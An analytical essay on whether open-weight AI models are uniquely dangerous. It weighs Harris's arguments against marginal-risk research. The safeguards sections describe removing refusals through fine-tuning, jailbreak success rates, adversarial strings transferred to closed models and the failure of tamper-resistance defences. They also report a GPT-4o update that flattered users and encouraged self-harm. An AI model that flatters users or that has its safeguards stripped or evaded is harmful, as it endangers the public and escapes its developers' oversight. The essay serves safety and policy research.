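# Is open-source AI uniquely dangerous? The arguments and the evidence

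## What the claim says and what open release is

In January 2024, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published an article by David Evan Harris under the headline "Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous". It was about AI models that anyone can download and run on their own machines, unlike services such as ChatGPT, which people can use only through a company's website or software. Harris argued that free download makes a powerful tool available to people who mean harm and leaves its maker unable to stop them, though he granted that openness has real benefits. Governments in Europe and the United States were writing their first rules for AI at the time and had not settled whether freely downloadable models should face lighter rules, stricter ones, or the same ones as other AI.

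Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and was previously a research manager on Meta's Responsible AI team, according to his Tech Policy Press contributor page, *David Evan Harris*. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, summarised an earlier Guardian op-ed in which he warned that anyone with adequate hardware could run Meta's LLaMA model without any safety system.

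Harris (2023) had already made the Spectrum article's argument in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, published on 4 December 2023 in the online magazine Tech Policy Press with the subtitle "No Exemptions". He believed that companies and advocacy groups were close to persuading the European Union to exempt such models from its AI Act, and he wanted lawmakers to refuse. The phrase "uniquely dangerous" does not appear in the December article, though one section heading is about why this kind of AI is "More Dangerous". Magazine editors often write the headlines, so the stronger phrase may not be Harris's own. By the summer of 2024, opponents of restriction were quoting it as the critics' position, as in *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank.

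### Weights, fine-tuning and hosting

The AI models at issue consist of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller amount of code that uses them. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into a good output, such as an answer. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the weights from three other components: the architecture, which defines the model's structure; the training code, which adjusts the weights; and the inference code, which runs the trained model.

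Nearly all the expense of making a model goes into training, which produces the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science, estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights are a set of files, and in 2023 Seger and colleagues put their usual size at under 256 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Anyone who copies the files has the trained model without having paid for the training.

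Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes, and speakers of a language the developer neglected might fine-tune it to handle that language better. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which is one kind of safeguard. Another kind works outside the model's weights, such as a filter that a company runs to check each question and answer.

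Whether the outer kind works at all depends on who hosts the model, that is, on whose computers it runs. When Anthropic hosts Claude, each request travels to machines under the company's control, and the company can log it, block it or close the account. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home sends nothing to anyone. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*: some companies control every dealing a customer has with the helper, while others let the customer take it home. (Websites such as Hugging Face also "host" models, but in a weaker sense. They store the files for others to download, and can delete their own copy, but have no say over the copies already taken.)

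### The range of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access that developers can offer: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release differs slightly from the others because it is a schedule for giving access to larger and larger groups. The table below uses a similar scale from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with small changes.

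| Form of release | What an outsider gets | What the developer keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything | Chinchilla (DeepMind) |
| App or website | Answers to typed requests | Weights, code, sight of each request | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| Programming interface | The same answers, fed into the outsider's own software | Weights, code, sight of each request | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
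| Fine-tuning through the interface | A customised model that still runs on the developer's machines | Weights, and sight of the customer's training examples | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | The model itself, to run and alter anywhere | Training data and often training code | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code with use restrictions | The model and the means to study how it came about | A legal claim against anyone who breaks the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
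| Fully open | All of that, with freedom to use it for any purpose | No exclusive control | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

The steps vary greatly in size. In the first four rows, the model stays on the developer's computers. A customer who fine-tunes it through an interface can change it a good deal, but Seger and colleagues point out that the company can read the training examples first and refuse a customer who uploads nerve-agent recipes. The company loses this control once people can download the model. It can release a closed model for download at any time, but it can never undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls this asymmetry one of the defining features of the subject.

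Some developers have tried options between open and closed release. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues recount that someone leaked the weights within about a week, and they have circulated publicly ever since.

Releasing the items listed below the weights in the table mostly helps science. With the training data and code, outsiders can check how a developer built a model, look for the source of a bias, or repeat the work. These releases help someone intent on misuse much less. Running downloaded weights requires inference code, but Seger and colleagues observe that programmers can easily write it and that a chatbot can write it for them. Training code helps somewhat more, because it records settings that worked well, which someone could use to improve a dangerous ability. But an outsider with the code and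 no weights would still have to pay the full cost of training. So for Harris's argument, whether people can download the weights or only use the model through an interface matters more than what else the developer publishes.

### "Open-source", "open-weight" and "unsecured"

Software developers have had a formal definition of "open source" since 1998. It has ten criteria, including free access to the source code, permission to make derived works, and no discrimination against any group of users or field of use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies the idea to AI as a legal freedom to use, study, modify and share a model for any purpose.

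Many well-known "open-source" models do not meet that standard. Meta described Llama 2, released in July 2023, as open source, but the licence barred companies with over 700 million monthly users from using it commercially without Meta's consent, and barred everyone from using its output to train other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, called the label misleading. Meta also did not publish the training data. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the weights, even if the developer withholds everything else.

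The stricter term still has no agreed meaning for AI. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) separates models that meet the Open Source Initiative's definition for AI from those that are fully open source. The Initiative requires weights, architecture, inference code and "sufficiently detailed data information", but not the complete training data. The paper's definition of fully open source requires that data as well. The Allen Institute's OLMo meets this definition, but DeepSeek-R1 and the models of the French company Mistral do not. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object to the loose use of the term because it overstates how much developers have disclosed.

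Licences matter less in a debate about danger than in one about software. Harris argues that militaries, criminal syndicates and scammers already act outside the law and will ignore the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite an allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Seger and colleagues set licensing aside for a similar reason and use "open-source" for any model whose architecture and weights the public can get for free.

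Harris wanted a word that described only availability. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used such a term, "Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights". "Dual-use" means fit for civilian and military purposes, and a foundation model is a general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, later explained "widely available" as open to the public by download or other means, and shortened the full term to "open foundation models". Harris shortened it to "unsecured", meaning both that the developer has chosen not to secure the weights and that the result threatens security.

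The first sense is descriptive, but the second is the conclusion he sets out to prove, so a reader who accepts the word has already accepted part of his argument. His word for closed models, "secured", is slanted the other way because it implies that nobody will steal or leak them. "Open-weight" describes only what the developer did, so it is the better term for asking whether Harris is right.

### Nine reasons

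The core of the article is a list of reasons why open-weight models are, in his view, the best choice for bad actors in almost every case. In his order:

1. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse and bias and disable abusive accounts, while nobody monitors a copy on a bad actor's own hardware.
2. Users can remove the safety features, sometimes with surprisingly simple changes to the code.
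3. Users can fine-tune the model to make it better at abuse, for instance at persuasion, misinformation or synthetic biology.
4. A hosted service can cap how much each user generates, whereas a private copy has no limit except the speed of the machine.
5. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw after release cannot patch or recall the copies already in circulation.
6. An open model can sift masses of public or stolen data in order to profile people and pick targets for scams and influence operations.
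7. Researchers have used open models to develop jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and some of these also work on closed models.
8. An open model can strip watermarks, the signals that identify content as AI-made, by rewording text or altering images, audio and video in bulk.
9. With its barriers gone, an open model can help to design dangerous materials, substances or systems, a topic on which closed services can restrict queries.

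Monitoring, rate limits and patching are controls that a developer gives up on the day of release, whereas profiling people and removing watermarks are things someone might then do with the model. Someone could also use a closed model for these purposes until its host noticed. Harris does not deny that people jailbreak closed systems, but he replies that a company can fix the weakness once it finds out. His argument therefore still depends on the developer's loss of control after an open release.

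Harris's evidence is also stronger for some items than for others. On dangerous materials, he cites significant risks that red-teamers, testers who attack a model to find its faults, found in early versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models. The tests suggest what a capable model might do before its developer has finished adding safeguards. Harris infers that anyone who wanted to could use an open model of similar ability in that condition.

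### Llama 2, GPT-4chan and the people he fears

Meta released Llama 2 with a 27-page "Responsible Use Guide". Other developers ignored the guide and produced "Llama 2 Uncensored", a version without the safety features, which Hugging Face offered for free download. One of Harris's undergraduates installed it in 15 minutes on a MacBook Pro with an older processor, then asked it how to build a bomb from household materials and how best to spend $100,000 on killing as many people as possible. Harris calls the answers compelling, "if not fully coherent". This is decent evidence that a student can get a model that doesn't refuse. But Harris reports no test of whether the answers would have worked, or whether they improved on what the student could have found with a search engine, so the example is little evidence of either.

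GPT-4chan, which is unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-4, began as an open model from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Its creator trained it further to write hate speech in the style of 4chan, an internet forum notorious for it, and advertised it as "The most horrible model on the internet". Hugging Face eventually took it down, after more than 1,500 downloads, but copies remained available elsewhere. The case shows that people can fine-tune an open model for abuse and that withdrawing it late does not stop its spread.

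Harris worries about two groups of users. He writes that individuals with little technical skill can already do serious harm, and his main example is sexual imagery of children and of people who did not consent to it. He worries more about "sophisticated threat actors", such as armies, intelligence agencies, terrorist organisations and criminal syndicates, which have their own staff and hardware. A few of them could train a powerful model from scratch, but for the hundreds or thousands that could not, a free download replaces an investment of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He compares this to nuclear weapons, which are still worth keeping in few hands even though we can't abolish them all.

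### What Harris does not claim

The article is more guarded than its later headline. Harris describes himself as a long-time participant in the open-source movement and says his students have contributed some 439,000 words to Wikipedia. He thinks it important that no single entity controls access to AI. He says that not every open model poses a threat, and he favours thresholds that would limit the strictest duties to more powerful systems. Although he asks for a pause in new open releases, he came to think that nearly all the rules he proposed should also apply to closed models.

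He would also let a developer release the weights of a model after showing that nobody can repurpose it for harmful misuse. Taken literally, this test would rule out any model that writes fluent letters, because it could also write fraudulent ones. A looser reading would require the developer to show only that the model resists reuse for the gravest harms. That would allow many more releases, and it fits better with his statement that some open models pose no threat.

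Llama 2 was once the best-known open model, but Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot now supply most of the strongest open-weight models. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, puts these about six months behind the best closed models, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at somewhat less than a year. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk from those models among well-resourced actors.

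## What "uniquely dangerous" would have to mean

The claim that open release is uniquely dangerous could mean any of three things. The property claim is that open release has hazardous properties no closed release has. The risk claim is that it adds more risk than a closed release of an equally capable model. The legal claim is that it deserves its own legal category. None of these entails the next, so evidence for the property claim does not settle what the law should be.

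The property claim is largely true. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones: wider access, easier customisation, local use, and the developer's inability to withdraw them or to monitor their use. Not all of these are hazards. Running a model locally helps a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company. Some are differences of degree. By January 2024 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its interface, and fine-tuning can undo a closed model's safeguards too. Some users run open models on commercial hosting platforms, whose operators know which models they are running and could help a developer watch for abuse. But only an open release leaves the developer unable to take the model back or to see what someone does with a copy at home.

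GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in 2019, shows why the risk claim does not follow from the property claim. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation, so it released four versions, from smallest to largest, between February and November, and found no evidence of misuse in that time. Nobody can recall GPT-2 or monitor its users, but later models write so much better that a propagandist would gain almost nothing from it today.

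Fake sexual images of real people show why the legal claim does not follow from the risk claim. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models had made the problem considerably worse. But these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook and have spread too far for anyone to withdraw, so the paper recommends acting against people who distribute the images or the model versions built to make them. A law could do that without regulating how the original developer released its model. Harris accepts the risk claim, but he would apply nearly all his rules to closed models too, and their developers could comply more easily. A separate legal category can also be more lenient, as in the EU's AI Act, which partly exempts open models.

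The risk claim also applies to only some kinds of risk. Tse and colleagues' framework covers only misuse and accidents, such as a flaw in one popular open model that spreads to the many products built on it. They left out systemic risks and the risk of people losing control of AI systems because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes these worse than closed release does.

### Four premises

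To get from the loss of control to the conclusion that a developer should not release a model openly, Harris needs four premises:

1. Open release removes controls that closed release keeps.
2. Those controls prevent serious harm.
3. Wrongdoers cannot get equivalent help elsewhere.
4. The benefits of open release do not outweigh the added harm.

Premise 1 alone implies only the property claim. Premises 1 to 3 together imply the risk claim, and adding premise 4 gives a reason to keep a model closed. The legal claim also requires that a rule about openness would work better than a rule about what a model can do that applies regardless of who holds the weights.

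Five of Harris's nine reasons support premise 1: no monitoring, removable safeguards, fine-tuning for abuse, no rate limits and no patching. Three others (profiling targets, stripping watermarks and designing dangerous materials) describe harmful uses. They are relevant to premise 2 because a host's controls might prevent such uses, but they aren't evidence of how often the controls succeed.

Harris's point that researchers have used open models to find jailbreaks for closed ones supports his argument less than it seems to. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. This is a real harm of open release, because one company's decision weakened other companies' safeguards. But it also casts doubt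 on premise 2. If outsiders can get past a closed model's safeguards with a string of characters, those safeguards prevent less harm than Harris's argument requires, at least until the company fixes the fault.

None of the nine reasons directly supports premise 3. Harris comes closest when he says that hundreds of hostile organisations could not afford to train a strong model. But an organisation that cannot build a model might still get around a closed model's safeguards, or use an open model from last year. Premise 4 isn't on the list, though Harris says elsewhere in the article that other arrangements could provide many of the benefits of openness without the risks.

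### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues designed a method for testing premises 2 and 3 for one kind of misuse at a time. Most of the 25 authors are academics, but some had a stake in the answer because they work for Meta, Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which have all backed open models. Their central idea is marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what society already faces from closed models and older technology such as web search. For instance, an open model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus but add very little risk if the same information is on the public internet.

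The method has six steps, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats. Spear-phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive email for a particular victim, will serve as an example.

1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst states what the harm is, how someone would cause it, and who that person is. A lone fraudster has different methods and resources from an intelligence service.
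2. *Establish the existing risk.* Fraudsters sent such emails long before open models existed, so the analyst needs to know how much damage they already did.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and laws against fraud.
4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* The analyst checks whether the open model gets more fraudulent emails past those defences. If a filter catches suspicious emails whether a person or a program wrote them, the model may add little.
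5. *Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.* Email companies can improve their filters, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* An estimate might depend, for example, on how quickly models get better or cheaper to run.

The fifth step adds that someone may still stop the attack further along, which the four premises leave out. Even if an open model gives a wrongdoer help that is unavailable elsewhere, a supplier may, for example, refuse to sell them a dangerous ingredient.

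Kapoor and colleagues then scored how well seven earlier studies, each about a different misuse, covered the six steps. Only a 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues, covered all six. It measured how common such images were, traced most of them to Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, and examined the possible defences. Of the other six studies, two gave partial evidence of marginal risk and four gave none. A study of biological weapons did not compare the help that models offer with information already on the internet. A study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of spreading it through fake accounts, which is probably larger.

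A low score means, as Kapoor and colleagues explain, that a study cannot show by itself that open models have increased the risk. It does not mean that the study was wrong, and some of the studies never set out to compare open models with anything else. Kapoor and colleagues also relied on their own judgement to assign the scores, and they picked only one study for each misuse. The exercise therefore gives good reason to think that in early 2024 researchers had not established premise 3 for most misuses, but no reason to think that the premise is false.

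The paper also applies the six steps directly to two misuses, with opposite results. For finding security flaws in software, it rates the marginal risk of open models as low. Attackers already had automated tools, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair the flaws first. A closed model's host would also struggle to tell an attacker from a programmer checking their own code. In the paper's test, ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted a known flaw in a piece of code.

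They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images, because a fine-tuned open model lets people with no skill make images of a particular person and because defences looked weak.

The software result rested on an explicit assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. The result is therefore a judgement about the models of early 2024, and it needs to be repeated for stronger ones.

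The approach spread quickly. Tech Brew (2024) interviewed Bommasani about a paper in *Science* in which he and other Stanford researchers examined the marginal risk of open models. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by marginal risk. Its definition of marginal risk allows for a release that reduces a risk, which might happen if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do. People who agree on this measure can still disagree widely about the size of the risk.

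### The argument from extreme capability

Seger and colleagues (2023) focus on what future models might be able to do rather than on the risk existing ones have added. They are mainly concerned with extreme risks, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, for example through new biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They conclude that some highly capable models will be too risky to release openly, at least at first. They do not say this of any model that existed in 2023, and they think open release had brought substantial net benefits until then.

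Much of Seger and colleagues' argument is about whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. When someone publishes a flaw in ordinary software, defenders usually gain more. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, and programmers can write a patch that fixes it completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Drawing on work by Shevlane and Dafoe, they argue that AI models are different. Attackers learn much more from the weights than they could otherwise discover. Developers do not understand their models well enough to trace the cause of every fault, their fixes tend to be imperfect, and they cannot make other people install them. Seger and colleagues call this conclusion tentative because the balance will vary with the model and the use.

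One factor in this analysis is "counterfactual possession", Shevlane and Dafoe's term for how likely attackers and defenders would be to get the same knowledge without the publication. For attackers, this is the same as premise 3. Both papers therefore accept that a release matters less if wrongdoers could get the same help anyway, but they differ over what to do while the evidence is missing.

Kapoor and colleagues scored the discussion of cyberattacks in Seger's paper poorly, saying it identified no clear attackers and did not compare open models with web search or jailbroken closed models. The criticism is fair if the question is whether open models had already made cyberattacks worse. But Seger and colleagues were mostly making a conditional claim about stronger models, and no study of Llama 2 could refute that claim.

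The argument from capability also has a weakness, because a model that could help design a pandemic virus would be dangerous on a company's own servers too, if users could jailbreak it or thieves could steal the weights. High capability makes any difference between open and closed release matter more, but we cannot infer the size of that difference from capability alone.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Without AI, 1% of them succeed. With closed models, whose safeguards stop some requests but not all, 1.5% succeed. With an equally capable open model, 2% succeed. How much the open release adds depends on the baseline:

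| Baseline | Successes a year without this release | Successes a year with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Closed models only | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| An equal open model is already out | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All three answers are correct, but they answer different questions. The comparison with no AI measures what AI as a whole has done, so a critic who cites it against open release also blames open release for the half an attack that closed models had already added. The comparison with closed models tests the risk claim. The comparison with an equal open model shows a developer what would change if it published the equivalent of a model people can already download.

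The example assumes that the number of attackers stays the same, and it ignores how much damage they do. A fuller formula for the harm that a release adds each year is:

(*N*₁ × *p*₁ − *N*₀ × *p*₀) × *H*

Here *N* is the number of people who try, *p* is the share who succeed, and *H* is the average harm from each success. The subscript 0 marks the baseline and 1 marks the period after the release. More people may try an attack if it becomes easier. If the open release raised the number of attempts from 100 to 150, 3 attacks would succeed, and the release would add 1.5 successful attacks over closed models instead of 0.5. A study that measured only each person's chance of success would miss the effect of the extra attempts.

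The last term, *H*, explains why Seger and colleagues concentrate on extreme capabilities. An average of half an extra fraud a year is a small problem for a country. If each successful attack killed 10,000 people, the same increase would mean 5,000 more deaths a year.

The baseline also changes over time. Astral Codex Ten argues that open models pose only a limited threat of AI takeover, even if companies learn to control their closed models and the open ones remain dangerous, because the best closed models' six-month lead would leave time for warnings and preparation. In the worked example, defenders might use those months to push the success rate below 2% before the open model arrives. This would work only if they used the time well, and only against threats they can prepare for in six months.

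### When small increases add up

If analysts measure each release only against what is already available, they can miss a large increase made up of small ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there would be 1 successful attack a year without AI, and that five open models come out in turn, each adding 0.2 attacks a year. A regulator who allowed any release that added less than 0.25 would approve all five, and the number of successful attacks would double to 2 a year.

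The *International AI Safety Report 2026* measures a release's marginal risk against the risk "already posed by existing models or other technologies". Each open model becomes part of that baseline once it is released, so several releases could each add little risk but add a lot together. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models if the harm becomes clear only after a later one.

One reply is that 0.2 is still the right figure for the developer of the fifth model, because 1.8 attacks a year will succeed even if that developer doesn't release it. Attributing the whole increase since before AI to every developer would also count the same harm several times. The five releases would add 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a total of 3, although only 1 extra attack a year succeeds. The framework of Kapoor and colleagues also allows baselines other than the most recent one, including hypothetical ones. A government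 deciding on a rule for all five models can compare a world with them to a world without them, and the difference is 1 attack a year.

This reply shows that the accumulation problem comes from using one baseline for every decision, and that marginal risk is still a sensible measure. Real increases may also not add up so neatly, because defenders can improve between releases. A harder case arises when two companies each have an equally capable model ready and each expects the other to publish. Each can say that its own release would add no risk. If both publish, the open models together add 0.5 successes over closed ones, and neither company thinks it is responsible. Each company also has a commercial reason to believe that its rival will publish. A rule that binds both companies would solve this, but better risk assessments by each company on its own would not.

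### Who should have to prove their case

When nobody knows how large the marginal risk is, decisions about release depend heavily on who has the burden of proof. Harris puts it on developers, who would have to prove that nobody can repurpose a model for harm before releasing it. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which decisions about openness also depend on "demonstrated safety".

Seger and colleagues ask for somewhat less. They want developers to assess the risks rigorously, including by letting testers fine-tune the model as a wrongdoer might, and to hold the model back if the risks outweigh the benefits. Developers would not have to prove that the model was harmless.

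Kapoor and colleagues put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They think governments should fund independent research into the risks and consider further intervention if it shows that the marginal risk is significant. They also think governments need sufficient justification before imposing rules that open developers would find costly to follow.

The main argument for putting the burden on developers is that they can reverse a mistaken decision to keep a model closed, but not a mistaken release. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set more cautious danger thresholds for open models, because few controls remain after release to make up for a mistake. Proof of harm is also harder to get when the harm begins on private machines, so a lack of known misuse is weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one.

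A strict demand for proof of safety, however, would amount to a ban, since no general-purpose model could meet it. If a company waits a year to release a model that would have been safe, researchers and businesses also lose a year's use of it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not count this loss.

The burden of proof can vary with the harm a model might do. If the worst plausible use of a model is ordinary fraud, a government can reasonably wait for evidence of harm, because victims report fraud, and banks and police can respond to it. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, the first clear evidence could be the epidemic itself, so a government can reasonably require the developer to test for that ability before release.

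## Whether safeguards survive open release

Harris's first premise is that open release removes controls that closed release keeps. Some of those controls are safeguards, either refusals the developer has trained into the weights or checks the host runs outside the model. These checks include reviewing who the customers are and screening each question and answer for dangerous content with programs called classifiers.

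Companies that host their own models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests and also run a classifier to catch harmful answers, because each safeguard fails some of the time. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* calls this layering defence in depth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model wrongly answers 1 in 5 dangerous requests and that a classifier misses 1 in 10 of those answers. Users would then receive harmful answers to 1 in 50 dangerous requests. The real rate may be higher, since a disguise that gets a request past the model may also get the answer past the classifier.

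### Filters stay with the host

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that safeguards run by the host don't come with a downloaded model. An attacker using the download therefore needs no skill to avoid the host's classifiers.

Some developers publish screening programs for others to run alongside their open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian. A bank that builds a customer-service bot on an open model has good reason to use one to protect its customers. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially disable such tools, so they don't stop a person who runs it to get a nerve-agent recipe.

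### Refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training does come with the download, but it is shallow. A language model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it processes trillions of tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). Refusal training comes afterwards and is much briefer. Kim (2026), in *The Open-Weight Problem*, describes it as a thin layer of behaviour on top of knowledge that stays in the weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* makes the same point about closed models, where refusals and classifiers guard against dangerous answers but leave the stored knowledge unchanged.

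*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress a model's refusals. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken them, so a hospital that adapts an open model to write medical notes may end up with one that refuses less than the original.

Hossain and colleagues altered 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights using nine methods, with 40 variations of each. They kept the most harmful result from the variations that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. Without that limit, they might have counted models that agreed to everything but could no longer do much. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Under the most harmful method, all 21 models scored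 above 0.74. This shows that the models no longer refused, but not that their instructions would have worked, because a convincing answer can still be wrong.

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that somebody else has already altered. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the number on Hugging Face at about 7,000. He counted them by searching for labels that their makers use, so the figure doesn't measure how well the models work or how many people use them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss for malicious tasks as a test before releasing it, and that hundreds of altered versions followed the release. Harris is therefore right that users can remove the safety features of an open model, often with little effort.

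### Closed models fail too

People also get past the safeguards on closed models, so this does not settle the comparison. The *International AI Safety Report* update collects developers' figures on prompt injection, which means giving a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. For major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half of the time, although the rate had been falling slightly. One study that invited many people to attack models this way collected over 60,000 successful attacks.

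A host can make those ten tries harder to get. If each try had the same independent chance of success, a 50% chance over ten tries would mean about 7% for each. An attacker whose account the host closed after three tries would succeed only about 19% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures and open new accounts, so the benefit would be smaller. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying for as long as they like.

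Closed models that customers can fine-tune have another weakness. Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can design training data that passes the company's checks but removes the model's safeguards, for instance by mixing a few harmful examples into a harmless set. But the company can still screen the altered model's answers.

The company can also fix faults it learns about after release. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. That fault came from training, not an attack, but a company can respond to a jailbreak in the same way, or improve the classifier instead. As Harris says, some jailbreaks that researchers develop on open models also work on closed ones, but closed developers can fix those too.

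Anthropic says that refusals and classifiers are hard to strengthen without making the model worse at harmless requests. A closed developer's safeguards therefore fail fairly often, but it can keep improving them, while an open developer has to rely on whatever it put into the weights before release.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make the safeguards in a model's weights harder to remove. In one approach, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that such an attack achieves less. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method of this type, called TAR, and reported that it was the first to hold up under the paper's own tests. Another approach, called unlearning, is meant to erase particular knowledge from a model.

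These defences have done much worse when other people attacked them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) leaves TAR out of its comparisons, partly because earlier tests had found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and left the model less fluent and less capable. Hossain and colleagues included TAR and four other defended versions of a Llama 3 model among the 21 models they tested, and all five failed. They used the weights that each defence's inventors had published, so poor copies of the defences can't explain the failures. The *International AI Safety Report* update cites research that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples.

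Casper and colleagues summarise the record by saying that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, whereas outside testers have confirmed only several hundred steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights and usually draws on several examples at once, so the gap is smaller than these numbers make it look. The defences still fail after an amount of training that an attacker could easily afford. One likely reason is that each method prepares the model for a narrow class of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different one. (Casper is also an author of *TamperBench* and *Deep Ignorance*, so these three assessments are not fully independent of one another.)

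### Leaving the dangerous material out

Refusal training, TAR and unlearning all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried removing that material from the training data instead. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text.

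Their filter had two stages. They first used a language model to list specialist terms from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to weapons. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and passed any document with fewer than two, which cleared over 90% of the documents. In the second stage, a classifier sorted the rest, separating documents about dangerous biology from those that only used the same vocabulary. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

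The team used the classifier sparingly. In the long first phase of training, it removed every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the total. In the short final phase, it again removed all the flagged documents for one model, but for another it kept those that the classifier had cleared. The filtering must have removed many harmless biology documents along with the dangerous ones, and O'Brien and colleagues say they deliberately removed too much rather than too little.

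The researchers tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could beat chance on the original test without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance, and they did no worse than the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

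The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps, over ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had withstood, the filtered models still knew much less about the subject than the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning on harmless text made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

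Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could cheaply run a few thousand more steps, but they expect good training data to be harder to get. The fairly harmless dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make, and a dangerous one might need rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues think it unclear whether getting such data would be much of an obstacle. If it is, the people best able to restore the missing knowledge already have a lot of it, and they have the least to gain from the model.

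### What filtering does not stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences, alone or together, survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

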